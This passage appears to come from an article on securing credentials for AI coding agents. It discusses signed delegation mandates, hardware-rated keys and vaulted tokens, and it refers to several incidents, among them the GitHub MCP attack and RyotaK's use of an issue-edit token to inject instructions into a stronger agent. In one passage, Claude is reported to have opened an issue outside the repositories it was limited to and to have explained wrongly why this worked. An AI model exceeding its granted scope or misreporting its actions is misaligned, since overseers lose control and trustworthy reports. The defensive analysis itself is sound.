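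Signing the mandate once lets the agent do routine work without interrupting the developer. If the agent passes work to another agent, the second mandate can't permit more or last longer than the first. The authenticator keeps a signed record of each request it approves or refuses, including whose mandate applied.

Because machines differ, the design rates a key in a security chip higher than one that exists only in software, and a service could require a certain rating before it lets an agent publish anything. In the cloud, a key would last for one task, and the agent would receive it only after a check confirmed that its environment had not been altered.

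The design has no full implementation. Ganesan expects it to block Comment and Control, the Nx malware and the Shai-Hulud worm, and to limit the damage from the GitHub MCP attack and several exploits of coding agents. These are judgements based on the incident reports, and nobody has measured the system's speed, ease of use or resistance to attack.

The prediction for Nx assumes that no usable credentials remain on the disk. But the Nx malware also took tokens that developers used for their own work. Protecting only the agent's login would leave those tokens on the disk, so the developer would have to move every other tool to safer credentials too. Some services might not support the new method. For those, the authenticator could obtain an ordinary token and hide it from the model, but that token would lack the new method's protections.

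Several attacks would remain possible even if the system worked as designed:

- A hijacked agent could do anything the mandate permits, such as adding harmful code to the right repository.
- Malware with administrator rights could defeat the check on which program is asking for a signature. It still couldn't copy the key from the chip.
- An attacker could try to break into the chip physically or take over the company's login system. Ganesan excludes both from the analysis.
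- Approval fatigue might lead the user to approve a harmful request. Ganesan says user studies would be needed to find out how carefully people read such requests.

In the GitHub MCP case, a mandate for one repository would have protected the private data, but so would one of GitHub's simpler fine-grained tokens. The new design would add more protection against malware that steals tokens, because a stolen bearer token works on the attacker's machine even if its scope is narrow.

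### Anthropic's objection to narrow scoping

When Anthropic redesigned Managed Agents, it chose not to rely on narrow scoping, which it said "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". Claude keeps getting more capable, so an assumption that is safe today may be wrong for the next model.

A more capable model still can't make a service accept a request that the token does not permit, but it can find a use for the token that the person who chose its scope did not foresee. Claude did this when it opened an issue outside the two repositories that Haulos had selected, although its explanation of why this worked was wrong. RyotaK found a similar problem in a GitHub workflow, where a token that allowed only issue edits was enough to inject instructions into a more powerful agent.

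The tokens in Anthropic's first design could start new, unrestricted sessions. A token like that is hard to limit by listing the files or repositories it may access. Keeping it out of the sandbox is safer than trying to predict everything a model might do with it.

However, vaults also rely on someone to decide which permissions are safe, because the agent can still do anything the hidden token and the proxy's rules allow. A more capable model may find a use for those permissions that this person missed.

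Anthropic's objection is therefore a good reason not to leave a token in the sandbox just because its scope looks harmless. It does not justify putting a broad token in a vault, because every unnecessary permission becomes more dangerous when a model is better at finding unexpected uses for it. Developers can test a token's limits by having a capable model look for ways around them, as Haulos does every night, and repeating the test when they change the model or the token's permissions.
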